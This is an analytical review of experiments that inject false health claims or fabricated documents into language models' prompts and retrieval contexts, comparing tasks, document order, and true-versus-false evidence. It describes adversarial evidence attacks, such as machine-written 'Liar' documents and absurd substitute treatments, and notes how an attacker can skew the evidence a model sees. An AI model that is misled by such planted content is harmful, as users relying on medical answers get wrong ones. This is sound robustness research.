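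A few of the injected claims that Zhao and Yang called unsupported may have been true or still in dispute, unless they screened the claims further. Sarrouti and colleagues labeled pairs of a claim and a piece of evidence in HealthVer, so the same claim can have several labels. One study in the dataset refutes the claim that vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19, and another supports it. The claim that the first known cases were in Wuhan is labeled "neutral" when paired with an abstract about bats and pangolins, because that abstract doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

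Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how much relevance matters. Most of their paper is about groups of models that debate an answer, but they began by testing single models on three tasks:

- WinoGrande, which tests common sense with two possible answers
- part of a dataset called ETHICS, in which the model judges whether something is morally acceptable
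- Complex Web Questions (CWQ), factual questions that the model answers in its own words

Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B answered each question alone and with different kinds of added text. A false passage about the question itself lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model and task. A false passage that belonged to another question changed accuracy by no more than 6 points, except for GLM-4.7-Flash on ETHICS, where accuracy fell by 19. Neither empty filler nor true but irrelevant text from Wikipedia changed accuracy by more than 6 points.

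Zhao and Yang's average losses on MedQA and PubMedQA, 3.5 and 5.8 points, are about as large as those Becker and colleagues found for irrelevant text. The 12.3-point loss on vaccine stance is at the lower end of the range they found for relevant misinformation. This comparison is rough, since the models and questions differ and Becker and colleagues' passages came without a warning. Still, a difference in relevance could produce a gap between tasks as large as the one Zhao and Yang found, even if the tasks' passages and answer lists had no effect.

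The source of the false claims can also change which task looks most vulnerable. Becker and colleagues had each of their three models write a set of false passages and then tested all three models on every set. Averaged over the models that read them, the drops in accuracy were:

| Model that wrote the false passages | ETHICS | WinoGrande | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 34.0 | 23.2 | 13.5 |
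| GLM-4.7 | 45.2 | 43.8 | 20.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 42.9 | 44.5 | 23.9 |

ETHICS looks much more vulnerable than WinoGrande with Llama-3.3's passages but slightly less vulnerable with GPT-OSS's, which almost double WinoGrande's drop. The questions, answer formats and answering models were the same in every row. Zhao and Yang used a single pool of claims, so their ranking of tasks could also change with a different pool.

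CWQ, the only open-format task in the table, had the smallest drop in every row. This is weak evidence against the idea that a list of answers protects a model, because CWQ also differs from the other tasks in its questions and false passages. Zhao and Yang's comparison has the same weakness. Two model judges both rated only 27% of CWQ passages as contradicting the correct answer and supporting the intended wrong one, compared with 37% for ETHICS.

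Llama lost 1 point on MedQA in Zhao and Yang's experiment, but this small loss doesn't show that exam questions are hard to disrupt. In *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B lost 21.1 points on MedQA after one irrelevant remark, chosen to draw the model toward a wrong option, was added to each question.

### Wrong labels without false beliefs

On the vaccine stance task, a model can mislabel a tweet without accepting the false claim. Hossain and colleagues rewrote misconceptions as plain assertions, such as "Coronavirus is caused by 5G", which look a lot like tweets. If one appears directly before a tweet, the model may classify the two as a single text.

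In an invented example, the claim "COVID vaccines change your DNA" appears before the tweet "Second dose booked for Tuesday". A model that answers "against" may have counted the claim as part of the tweet. The note that the claim is unsupported could push the answer the other way, because dismissing a vaccine myth sounds favorable to vaccines, and this would cause errors on tweets that oppose them. The model could make either error even if its stored knowledge about vaccines were accurate.

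This mistake is specific to text classification tasks. On MedQA, a claim about 5G is only a distraction, since the question isn't about anyone's opinion. Marking clearly where the tweet begins and ends would test this explanation. If the drop mostly disappeared, the model would have been failing to separate the claim from the tweet. Some of the drop could also come from tweets whose correct label was already unclear.

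On PubMedQA, the false claims instead shifted answers from "yes" to "maybe". On an item like the one about statins before bypass surgery, the passage would still give the model both rates, but the model would no longer commit to the conclusion they support.

Since "maybe" is seldom the correct answer in PubMedQA, a model that hedges more will nearly always lose accuracy. But hedging is different from adopting a false belief. A doctor or patient could miss a treatment that works because of an unwarranted "maybe", or choose a harmful one because of a confident wrong answer. An irrelevant claim about COVID-19 gives the model no reason to doubt a trial of statins. The warning itself may be one cause of the hedging, because a prompt that opens with an unsupported health claim could make the model more cautious about health claims in general.

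MedQA has no "maybe" option, so a model that becomes less certain must still choose one of four diagnoses or treatments, and its answer doesn't change if the correct option remains the most likely. On PubMedQA and vaccine stance, the same loss of confidence can move the answer to "maybe" or "neutral". This could help explain why performance dropped least on MedQA even though it has no evidence passage. Robustness would then depend on which answers are available, and a closed format with a noncommittal option might do worse than one without.

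The three tasks therefore differ in several ways at once:

| | PubMedQA | MedQA | Vaccine stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence passage | Yes | No | No |
| Possible answers | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Noncommittal answer | "Maybe" | None | "Neutral" |
| Items about COVID-19 | None | Few, if any | All |
| What determines the correct answer | The article's findings | Medical knowledge | The author's attitude |
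| Average change in accuracy | −5.8 | −3.5 | −12.3 |

Comparing three tasks can't separate the effects of this many differences, even with thousands of items per task. The loss on vaccine stance could mean that relevance to COVID-19 matters most, or that tasks about attitudes are easier to disrupt than tasks about facts. The lack of an evidence passage is a weaker explanation, because MedQA has none either.

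### Harmless changes and warnings

Zhao and Yang did not include a control with a harmless sentence, although some tasks may be more sensitive than others to any change in the prompt. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) measured sensitivity to wording without misinformation. It tested small models at temperature 0 on 200 questions from each of several medical datasets, with five wordings of every question.

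Mistral 7B scored 34.0% on MedQA when prompted to answer as a practicing physician, and 50.5% when given only the question and the options. On PubMedQA, the physician prompt again produced the lowest score, 34.5%, and the highest was 45.5%.

Hariprasad tested three other instruction-tuned models. Across all four, the gap between the best and worst wording averaged 11.5 points on MedQA and 17 on PubMedQA, and three of the four had a larger gap on PubMedQA. Zhao and Yang's results put the two tasks in the same order, although Hariprasad's experiment involved no misinformation.

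The gaps are not comparable with Zhao and Yang's drops, because the gap between the best and worst of five wordings will be larger than the gap between two wordings chosen in advance. Rewording can also raise accuracy. Zhao and Yang's own rewriting into everyday language lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on average, so a change of wording doesn't automatically lower it by 7. Hariprasad's results do suggest that PubMedQA may be more fragile than MedQA for reasons unrelated to misinformation.

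The warning that the claims were unsupported also complicates the comparison. In part of their study, Becker and colleagues ran debates between three copies of a model, all given the same false passage. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, the exception being Llama-3.3 on CWQ. The gain was as large as 18 points when the copies voted on the answer.

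Zhao and Yang's figures probably understate the damage the same claims would do without a warning. The warning may also have changed the differences between the tasks, since it can help more on one task than on another. A model has to work out which part of the prompt the warning refers to, which could be harder when the rest of the prompt is a tweet that may itself contain doubtful claims about vaccines.

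### A comparison of tasks for teams of agents

Li, Mi and colleagues (2026) had much the same difficulty outside medicine in an earlier study, *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, first released in 2025. They tested systems in which several language models exchange information while working on a task together. Their dataset, MisinfoTask, contains 108 realistic tasks in five categories, and each task comes with misinformation to plant in the system.

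"Misinformation toxicity" is a score for how far a system's output reflects the planted misinformation. Across all tasks, it rose from 1.28 without an attack to 4.71 with one, while the share of tasks the systems completed successfully fell from 87.47% to 67.70%.

Li and colleagues also broke down the toxicity scores by category for four models and found some categories more susceptible than others. They attributed the differences to the nature of the tasks and to the points at which the misinformation entered the system, but the comparison can't separate these two causes. As with Zhao and Yang's claims, each category also had its own misinformation, some of which may have been easier to believe or closer to what the task required.

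The category scores also lack a clean baseline. Toxicity averaged 1.28 before anyone planted anything, so a category that scored high under attack may already have scored high before it. The 108 tasks are split across five categories, an average of about 22 each, far fewer than Zhao and Yang's 100 per dataset.

The timing of misinformation alone can greatly affect how often models adopt it. In Becker and colleagues' debates among three models, one of them misinformed, the other models adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first. If misinformation tended to enter late in one of Li and colleagues' categories, that category could look especially vulnerable even if its tasks were no easier to disrupt than the rest.

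## Experiments that place true evidence beside false evidence

Zhao and Yang did not test the same question with and without an evidence passage. Other researchers have come closer by giving a model a health question with a true document, a false document, both or neither. Their results help show whether a true document protects an answer from a false one, although a true document can raise accuracy without providing that protection.

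### Clean gain, protection and majority

Call a model's accuracy $A_0$ with no document, $A_T$ with a true document, $A_F$ with a false one and $A_{TF}$ with both. The *clean gain* from the true document is $A_T-A_0$. Its *protection* is the amount by which it shrinks the loss from the same false document:

$$\text{protection}=(A_0-A_F)-(A_T-A_{TF})$$

Suppose that a true document raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, and that a false document lowers accuracy by 20 points whether or not the true one is present. Accuracy with the false document is then 40% without the true document and 60% with it. Protection is zero because the false document does the same damage in both cases, even though the improvement looks like robustness. In general, the improvement from $A_F$ to $A_{TF}$ is the clean gain plus the protection, so readers can't separate the two if a paper reports only this improvement.

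A system that retrieves ten passages can also do well because most of them are true. This majority effect matters for search engines, but it has little bearing on a task that supplies one passage.

### One document at a time

The largest experiment of this kind is *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Waterloo. It used health questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests for search engines. Of these, 22 were from 2020 and covered COVID-19 treatments, and 27 were from 2021 and covered other treatments, such as duct tape for warts. Human assessors had already judged web documents for each question. A helpful document agrees with the medical consensus and a harmful one contradicts it. Each question came with up to ten helpful and ten harmful documents.

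They added six kinds of false documents that a language model had written for an earlier study. Two kinds reworded harmful documents, one reversed the facts in helpful documents, and two imitated examples of harmful documents, taken either from the same question or from other questions. The model wrote the last kind, called "Liar", from scratch to support the wrong answer, so a Liar document is in effect a full-length targeted claim.

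Each question also had three phrasings. The neutral one was "Can dupixent treat eczema?" The consistent one suggested the correct answer ("My doctor told me that Dupixent can treat eczema"), and the inconsistent one cast doubt on it ("I don't believe that. Right?").

Six models answered in their own words, and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each answer took the correct side. A second model judge mostly agreed with it, with a kappa of 0.90 on the 2020 questions and 0.82 on the 2021 ones. No human checked the judgments, so both judges could share the same mistakes. These are the percentages of correct answers with the neutral phrasing and at most one document:

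| | GPT-4.1, 2021 questions | Six-model average, 2021 | GPT-4.1, 2020 questions (COVID-19) | Six-model average, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 88.9 | 75.4 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
| Helpful | 98.2 | 96.2 | 95.3 | 93.4 |
| Harmful | 37.7 | 37.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Liar | 4.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 | 21.3 |

The clean gain on the 2021 questions is about 21 points on average. It is smaller for GPT-4.1, which got 24 of the 27 questions right without help and so could improve on only three. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 97.4%.

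Some kinds of false document did much more damage than others. GPT-4.1 scored 34.5% with reversed facts but 61% to 63% with reworded harmful documents, well above its score with the human-written originals. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that a reworded document keeps the weaknesses of the original, while one written from scratch can be fluent and confident throughout. That could explain why Liar documents did the most damage, but not why rewording made harmful documents less damaging. Perhaps the model that reworded them also toned them down.

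All six models resisted false documents better on the COVID-19 questions. Amirshahi and colleagues think developers may have trained models more heavily against pandemic misinformation. But the COVID-19 documents came from news from the early months of the pandemic, while the others came from a general web crawl, so the COVID-19 documents may also have been less misleading.

### Few questions, many documents

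The 37.7% for harmful documents comes from 175 documents that belong to only 27 questions. The paper's 95% interval, 30.9% to 45.1%, is what one would expect from 175 independent answers, but answers to the same question tend to be correlated, so the interval is probably too narrow.

In the worst case, a model would give the same answer to every document on a question, leaving only 27 independent answers and an interval of roughly 19% to 56%. The true uncertainty is somewhere between the two, and Miller's clustered standard errors would give a better estimate. A fall from 88.9% to 37.7% is larger than sampling error would explain even in the worst case, but a gap of five or ten points between two kinds of document may not be.

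The baseline is also slightly mismatched, because it counts each question once, while the test with documents counts a question once for each of its documents. If the questions with the most web pages are also the easiest, part of the clean gain comes from this weighting.

### A mistaken user with and without a document

The three phrasings allow a test of protection that Amirshahi and colleagues did not make themselves. The inconsistent phrasing puts a mistaken belief into the user's question, much as Zhao and Yang's false claims did, and the helpful document serves as the evidence passage. These are six-model averages for the 2021 questions:

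| | Neutral phrasing | Inconsistent phrasing | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 75.4 | 60.5 | 14.9 |
| Helpful document | 96.2 | 92.4 | 3.8 |

Measured in odds, the document doesn't protect against the mistaken belief, which divides the odds of a correct answer by 2.0 without the document and by 2.1 with it. In percentage points, the document seems to remove three quarters of the damage, a protection of 11 points. But halving the odds lowers accuracy by about 15 points when it starts at 75% and by only about 4 when it starts at 96%. The smaller drop could therefore come entirely from the document raising accuracy when the mistaken belief is absent.

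The better scale depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants fewer wrong answers would be right to count the 11 points, but they are not evidence that a model becomes harder to mislead once it has a passage to read. The 11 points also amount to only about three questions out of 27. On the COVID-19 questions, the inconsistent phrasing lowered the models' scores by 1.5 points without a document and not at all with one, so a document could prevent only a small loss.

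### One true document against one false document

In the paired experiment, GPT-4.1 received a helpful document and a false one together, in both orders, with up to ten pairs per question. GPT-4.1 was the only model in this test. The paper's text gives these percentages, which can be set beside the results for single documents:

| False document | Questions | No document | Helpful only | False only | Helpful, then false | False, then helpful |
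|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 2021 | 92.5 | 97.4 | 1.7 | 39.1 | 45.0 |
| Imitation of harmful documents on the same question | 2021 | 92.5 | 97.4 | 7.4 | 41.1 | 48.8 |
| Imitation of harmful documents on the same question | 2020 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 55.0 | 68.3 | 76.7 |

The first two rows use the consistent phrasing. The third probably does too, although the paper labels it as neutral. Its figure for the false document alone matches the figure for the consistent phrasing in the paper's table, where the neutral figure is 39.9%.

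Here the helpful document does protect the model. A Liar document lowers accuracy by 90.8 points on its own and by 52 to 58 points when the prompt also contains a helpful document. It divides the odds of a correct answer by about 700 without the helpful document and by about 50 with it. Both odds figures are rough, because the accuracy without documents is based on 27 answers, but the difference between them is very large.

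The protection that a true document gives against a false one is far from complete. GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of these questions correctly with no document, but fewer than half with one true and one false document. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that helpful evidence "minimizes the impact" of false content, but this drop in accuracy is too large to support that claim.

### HealthContradict

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison more cleanly, with more questions and yes/no answers. It has 920 items built from documents in the TREC health tracks of 2019, 2021 and 2022. Each item has a question, a document that supports the correct answer and a document that contradicts it. No document appears twice. The items cover only 81 questions, some of them from the same 2021 set that the Waterloo researchers used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

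Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, repeated the test on six open models, most of them newer. The last row of the table below shows the average for these six models. The final column gives the protection in points, first when the correct document comes before the false one and then when it comes after.

| | No document | Correct only | False only | Correct, then false | False, then correct | Protection |
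|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 | 10.0 / −3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 | 25.7 / 21.2 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 10.1 / 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 | 29.7 / 24.5 |
| Han and colleagues' six models | 82.4 | 91.6 | 42.5 | 82.5 | 71.4 | 30.8 / 19.7 |

A correct document reduced the harm from a false one in nine of the ten comparisons. For Han and colleagues' models, this also holds on the odds scale, where the false document divides the odds of a correct answer by 6.3 on its own but by only 2.3 or 4.4 beside a correct one. However, these models did no better on average with both documents than with neither, and they did about 11 points worse than with neither when the false document came first.

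GPT-4o's results show why it helps to separate the gain from correct evidence from protection against false evidence. The model scored 94.5% and 81.1% with conflicting documents, but most of its improvement over the false document alone was the 20-point gain that the correct document also produced when no false document was present. When the false document came first, the correct one did not reduce the damage at all. On the odds scale, the correct document gave GPT-4o no protection in either order and gave GPT-4.1-mini little or none.

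In Zhang and colleagues' table, GPT-4o did better with conflicting documents than with no document, by 17 points in one order and almost 4 in the other. Their text, however, says that every model did worse.

Unusually, the correct document lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 8 points. The same document raised it by 6.5 points in Han and colleagues' version of the test, possibly because they put the prompt into the chat format that the model's developers intended. The clean gain from a passage evidently depends on more than whether the passage is true.

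The wording of the prompts could also account for some of the protection that a correct document provides. The prompt instructed the model to answer from its parametric knowledge when there was no document, and from the context when there was any. A model that follows a single false document is therefore following instructions, but the test counts its answer as wrong. When two documents disagree, the instruction no longer determines an answer, so the model may fall back on what it learned in training. A correct document might then help simply because it contradicts the false one, even if the model can't identify which is more reliable.

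These documents can also be more direct than the abstracts in PubMedQA. One HealthContradict page recommends exercise as "a key part of your get-healthy strategy" for lowering cholesterol, which more or less states the answer. A PubMedQA abstract may protect less against a false claim because it lacks its conclusion, so a model has to reason correctly from the rest before the abstract can contradict the claim.

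### The order of the documents

Reversing the order of the two documents changed 18.6% of answers on average in Han and colleagues' experiment. All six models did better when the correct document came first, by 11.1 points on average. The gap was 19.3 points for Phi-4 and 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the six. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with near certainty in one order and "no" with near certainty in the other.

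The gap was significant for five of the six models under McNemar's test, but the test treated the 920 items as independent even though some share a question. If items that share a question always gave the same result, and every question had the same number of items, the gap would still be significant for Phi-4, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B but not for Llama-3.1-8B or Meditron3-8B.

Other results differ on which order is better. Of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, four did better with the correct document first and four with it second, though two of those gaps were under one point. Order made almost no difference to Meditron3-8B in their test, but in Han and colleagues' test the model did 7 points better with the correct document first. In the Waterloo pairs above, GPT-4.1 did 6 to 8 points better with the helpful document second. Amirshahi and colleagues regard this difference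 as minimal, and with so few questions it could be chance.

Position therefore seems to matter for many models, but whether earlier or later evidence has more influence depends on the model and probably on the prompt format. This makes any experiment that uses only one order harder to interpret. Zhao and Yang always put the false claim before everything else, including the abstract in PubMedQA. For models like those in Han and colleagues' study, the abstract would then be in the less favorable position.

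### When false passages outnumber true ones

Amirshahi and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with ten passages at once. In one experiment, they split all the documents into overlapping 512-word pieces and used a standard ranking program to select the ten most relevant to each question. For the 2021 questions, about 94% of the selected passages were machine-written and false. GPT-4.1 answered 17.3% of these questions correctly with the consistent phrasing, 13.0% with the neutral phrasing and 4.3% with the inconsistent phrasing. For the COVID-19 questions, the corresponding figures were 43.7%, 24.9% and 24.9%.

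The paper describes this as conventional retrieval, but the collection was unusual. It held six machine-written false documents for every helpful one, so the false documents made up about 77% of the 2021 collection before ranking. The ranking program also favored them, but most of the imbalance came from the collection itself.

In another experiment they fixed the proportions. One set of prompts began with eight helpful passages and ended with two false ones, and GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly. The other set began with eight false passages and ended with two helpful ones. With the consistent phrasing, the results for this second set can be compared with those for a single false document:

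| False text | Questions | One false document alone | Eight false passages and two helpful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 2021 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Reversed facts | 2021 | 39.7 | 26.0 |
| Liar | 2020 | 31.1 | 25.0 |
| Imitation of harmful documents on the same question | 2020 | 55.0 | 37.4 |
| First kind of rewording ("Rewriter") | 2020 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| Second kind of rewording ("Paraphraser") | 2020 | 87.1 | 87.5 |

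With two helpful passages and eight false ones, GPT-4.1 was about as accurate as it had been with a single false document, or less accurate. Adding one helpful document to one Liar document had raised its accuracy from 1.7% to around 40%. The percentages in the ten-passage test are all close to multiples of 1/16 or 1/23, which suggests that only 16 COVID-19 questions and 23 others had enough passages. If so, a difference of four points is a single question, but a difference of 35 or 40 points is too large to be chance.

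Even so, the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from false passages outnumbering helpful ones. The majority always came first, so proportion and position changed together. The experiment also lacked a prompt with ten false passages and no helpful ones, which was needed to test whether the two helpful passages had any effect. A Waterloo thesis that includes this study, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (2026), concludes that a single helpful document in an otherwise adversarial pool "substantially improves robustness". The paired results support that for a pool of two, but the ten-passage results don't. The thesis also reports that document order affects claim verification.

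A majority of false passages probably matters most when they all support the same answer. In Zhou and colleagues' mixed prompts, the false statements outnumbered the true one, but each supported a different option, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, varied the proportion in smaller steps and shuffled the passages to limit the effect of position. The test used 100 questions about common misconceptions, with three passages each. The table gives attack success rates, with each model's answers without passages as the baseline:

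| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Surprisingly, GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers even when all three passages were supposed to be sound (top row). Replacing one of them with a false passage raised the loss to only 31, and replacing all three raised it to 42. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would blame misinformation for all 42 lost answers, when it can account for only 14.

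The passages meant to be accurate came from an automatic Wikipedia search for the question and its correct answer, and Yigit-Sert suggests that some were noisy or incomplete. The prompts also differed. Only the version with passages asked for a one-sentence answer if possible, and an answer that left out the correct fact counted as wrong. Either way, a passage has to address the question to protect a model from misinformation. A loosely related passage may lead the model to give wrong answers to questions it would have answered correctly from stored knowledge.

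An earlier medical benchmark, MedRGB, suggests that the kind of question matters too. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering*, changed the share of factually correct documents among those they gave to a model. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with five documents was:

| | No documents | All five false | All five correct |
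|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 47.0 | 40.8 | 59.4 |
| BioASQ (yes/no research questions) | 82.9 | 70.6 | 85.3 |
| MedQA | 79.2 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| MMLU (medical exam questions) | 88.3 | 80.4 | 81.4 |

Whether the documents were true mattered a good deal on the two sets of research questions but hardly mattered on the exam questions, where GPT-4o-mini did better with no documents at all. Part of the difference between having documents and having none may come from the prompt, which also made the model answer a side question about each document.

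The false documents also addressed side questions rather than the exam questions themselves. Ngo and colleagues had GPT-4o change each document so that it gave a wrong answer to its side question, which might concern only a detail of the case. For example, a false detail about how obesity affects menstrual cycles need not change the diagnosis of an underweight gymnast. On PubMedQA, where correct documents helped most, a similar change is more likely to affect the finding that the question asks about, so false documents could also do the most harm there.

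## Experiments in which the evidence passage itself is false

When the evidence passage is false, as in the invented cold trial where 7.1 days was changed to 3.1, a model can avoid the wrong answer only by not relying on the passage, even though it is supposed to use it.

Sometimes, though, a model should answer from the passage even when the passage is false. If a trial report has been altered to say that antibiotics shorten colds, the correct answer to "Do antibiotics shorten a cold?" is still no, but the correct answer to "According to this trial, do antibiotics shorten a cold?" is yes. Many prompts allow both readings, so readers have to check what the researchers asked for before counting an answer as an error.

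### Clinical trials of bowling balls and heroin

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested models on medical evidence that was often absurd. They started from MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions taken from Cochrane reviews, which summarize all the good trials of a treatment (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026, *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*). Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or no different with a treatment than with an alternative, such as a placebo. Each comes with reports of the relevant randomized trials, about two on average. The correct answer is the Cochrane experts' conclusion.

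Mo and colleagues kept the 203 questions for which the evidence supported a clear conclusion. They then had GPT-5-mini replace the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with four kinds of substitute:

- made-up words such as "blirbex"
- real treatments for other conditions, such as insulin
- everyday objects, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card
- poisons and illegal drugs, such as mustard gas or heroin, with "(toxic dose)" added to those that can kill in an overdose

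GPT-5-mini refused to rewrite three of the trials with poisons, which left 809 altered questions. Everything else in the reports stayed the same, including the numbers. In one altered HIV trial, 80% of the "ladder" group started antiretroviral treatment within 12 months, compared with 72% of the standard-care group.

Nine models answered the questions with and without the trial reports, with "uncertain" as an allowed answer. They ranged from small open models to Llama-3.1-405B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, all from 2025 or earlier. The main measure was the *evidence adherence rate*, the share of answers that match the original Cochrane conclusion. For example, if the real drug raised the cure rate and heroin replaces it in the question, a model that answers "higher" counts as adhering to the evidence. The rate is calculated like accuracy, but a high score on an altered question isn't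 necessarily good.

Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the substitutes than for the real treatments. With the reports, the substitution made little difference to their answers, which were much the same for poisons as for made-up words. This was true whether they chose from the list or answered in their own words.

Mo and colleagues also tried a skeptical prompt, which told the models to question whether the evidence was plausible and to lean toward "uncertain" if it wasn't. The substitution still raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. Llama-3.1-405B was about as insensitive to the substitution as the 8B version, and a model with extra medical training did no better. Where answer probabilities were available, the median probability of the chosen answer was above 90%.

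The models' safety training had no visible effect either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 responses. When the evidence was present, up to 80% of the responses about poisons showed no sign that the model had noticed anything odd. In some responses the model did object, for example by saying that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment and questioning the article. In others it reinterpreted the absurd treatment to make it plausible, for example by suggesting that "SIM card" might mean a "flat, possibly absorbable" material.

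Reinterpretations like this may explain why everyday objects hardly raised the share of "uncertain" answers under the skeptical prompt, even though the models showed more awareness that something was wrong with these objects than with the other substitutes. A model can apparently identify a SIM card as a strange treatment and still answer that it worked.

The models were not reliably careful when they had no evidence. GPT-5-mini, when asked in an open format to compare the nerve agent sarin with support for self-management, replied that both groups had improved and that the differences between them were small, although it had no trial to base this on. An experiment that compares answers with and without a false passage therefore needs to examine both, because the answer without the passage may also be made up.

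Two attempts to stop models from accepting false evidence had little effect on the two small models Mo and colleagues tested. In one, a second model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence, and the prompt included its warning. In the other, the tested model first answered from stored knowledge and was then given that answer alongside the evidence. Both methods made the models more likely to mention the problem with the evidence in their reasoning and slightly more likely to answer "uncertain", but the models still tended to accept the evidence.

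### Was it wrong to follow these trials?

This behavior partly follows the task instructions. In the standard multiple-choice prompt, "higher" means that "the evidence shows" a higher outcome with the treatment, so a model that answers "higher" for the ladder trial has reported the trial correctly. A model could have answered "uncertain" for an absurd trial, since that option covered evidence of very low certainty, but the prompt did not include an instruction to check the trial against background knowledge.

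The skeptical prompt did include an instruction to question the evidence, so the small change under that prompt is the clearest failure in the study. A model that accepts a bowling ball as a treatment despite that instruction is doing the task wrong, however the task is interpreted.

Some substitutes also warrant more doubt than others. New drugs do have names like "blirbex", and a model that distrusted every trial of an unfamiliar drug would be useless for reviewing research. A trial of insulin for a new condition could also be genuine. Following the evidence is usually reasonable in both cases, so the worrying result is that the models treated heroin and bowling balls in nearly the same way as these plausible treatments.

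The evidence adherence rate probably overstates the problem for everyday objects, because the original conclusion was "no difference" for 46% of the questions. If a trial finds that a bowling ball did no better than a placebo, the finding fits common sense, and a model can give this answer without contradicting its prior knowledge. A breakdown by original conclusion would show how often the models answered that an object or a poison helped.

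The study also differs from the injection experiments described earlier because the question changed along with the evidence. Its results therefore don't show how much a false trial report would have reduced accuracy.

### Following evidence and resisting it

A model that follows its evidence closely is useful when the evidence is sound and easy to mislead when it isn't. The trade-off is easiest to see in questions with two possible answers where the passage contradicts the model's stored knowledge, so that exactly one of the two is right. Let $q$ be the share of these conflicts in which the passage is right. Let $f_T$ be how often the model follows a true passage and $f_F$ how often it follows a false one. Then

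$$\text{accuracy}=q\,f_T+(1-q)(1-f_F)$$

If a model follows 95% of passages, whether they are true or false, it gets 86% of the conflicts right when nine passages in ten are true, but only 14% when nine in ten are false. A model that follows half of them at random gets 50% in both cases. Making a model less likely to follow passages, regardless of whether they are true, therefore helps only if most of the passages that contradict it are false. This is unlikely with well-chosen sources, but an attacker can cause it for a particular question.

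The solution is to widen the gap between $f_T$ and $f_F$, which varies between models. In the HealthContradict results above, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini scored about equally well when given only a correct document, but GPT-4o did far better when given only a false one. A model can evidently use sound evidence well without being equally prone to believe false evidence.

Mo and colleagues' results are discouraging because their falsehoods were so easy to spot. A model that accepts a trial of bowling balls is very unlikely to reject a trial in which someone has changed 7.1 days to 3.1, since nothing about the altered report looks strange. The model would need prior information that gives the true result, or at least makes it likely, and would have to give that information more weight than the passage.

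An experiment on this trade-off should include cases where the model should change its answer as well as cases where it should not. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tests seven models on both. The models should resist its counterfactual evidence but revise their answers when the evidence is newer than their training, as with the result of the 2026 World Cup final.

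The paper also accounts for whether a model was right, and how confident it was, before it saw any evidence. Resisting the evidence is only desirable if the model was already right. The seven models balanced their initial answers against the evidence differently, which suggests that one model's behavior is a poor guide to another's.

### Reversed evidence in fact-checking

In claim verification, a model receives a claim and an evidence passage, and answers with a label such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The task therefore has both a closed answer format and a supplied passage. If these two features of task structure were enough to protect a model from misinformation, the model should do well here.

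*Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023) is one dataset for this task. It pairs 1,504 claims about the coronavirus with sentences from scientific articles. Journalists wrote some of the claims and the annotators wrote the others. The claims are in everyday language while the evidence is in the formal language of journal articles, so a model can't simply match words.

In the second study of the Waterloo thesis, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, Shakiba Amirshahi tested five models on scientific claims from Check-COVID and news rumors from Emergent. When she reversed the stance of the evidence, the models often reversed their verdicts on both. As with the health questions, false documents that a model had written from scratch misled the tested models more than harmful text from real sources did.

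Amirshahi treats these reversals as a vulnerability and asks whether models reason over the evidence or mostly follow its stance. A reversal alone can't answer that question. If the task is to say whether the evidence supports the claim, a careful reader will also change the verdict when the evidence's stance changes. The reversal is an error only if the task is to say whether the claim is true. Distinguishing a careful reader from a model that just follows the stance would require documents that draw a strong conclusion from weak evidence.

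Pairs of conflicting documents raise a similar problem. In the thesis, models struggled to give stable verdicts on such pairs, but it isn't obvious which of the three usual labels they should have settled on. Choosing "supported" or "refuted" means ignoring half of the evidence, and "not enough information" is an odd label when there is plenty of information but it conflicts.

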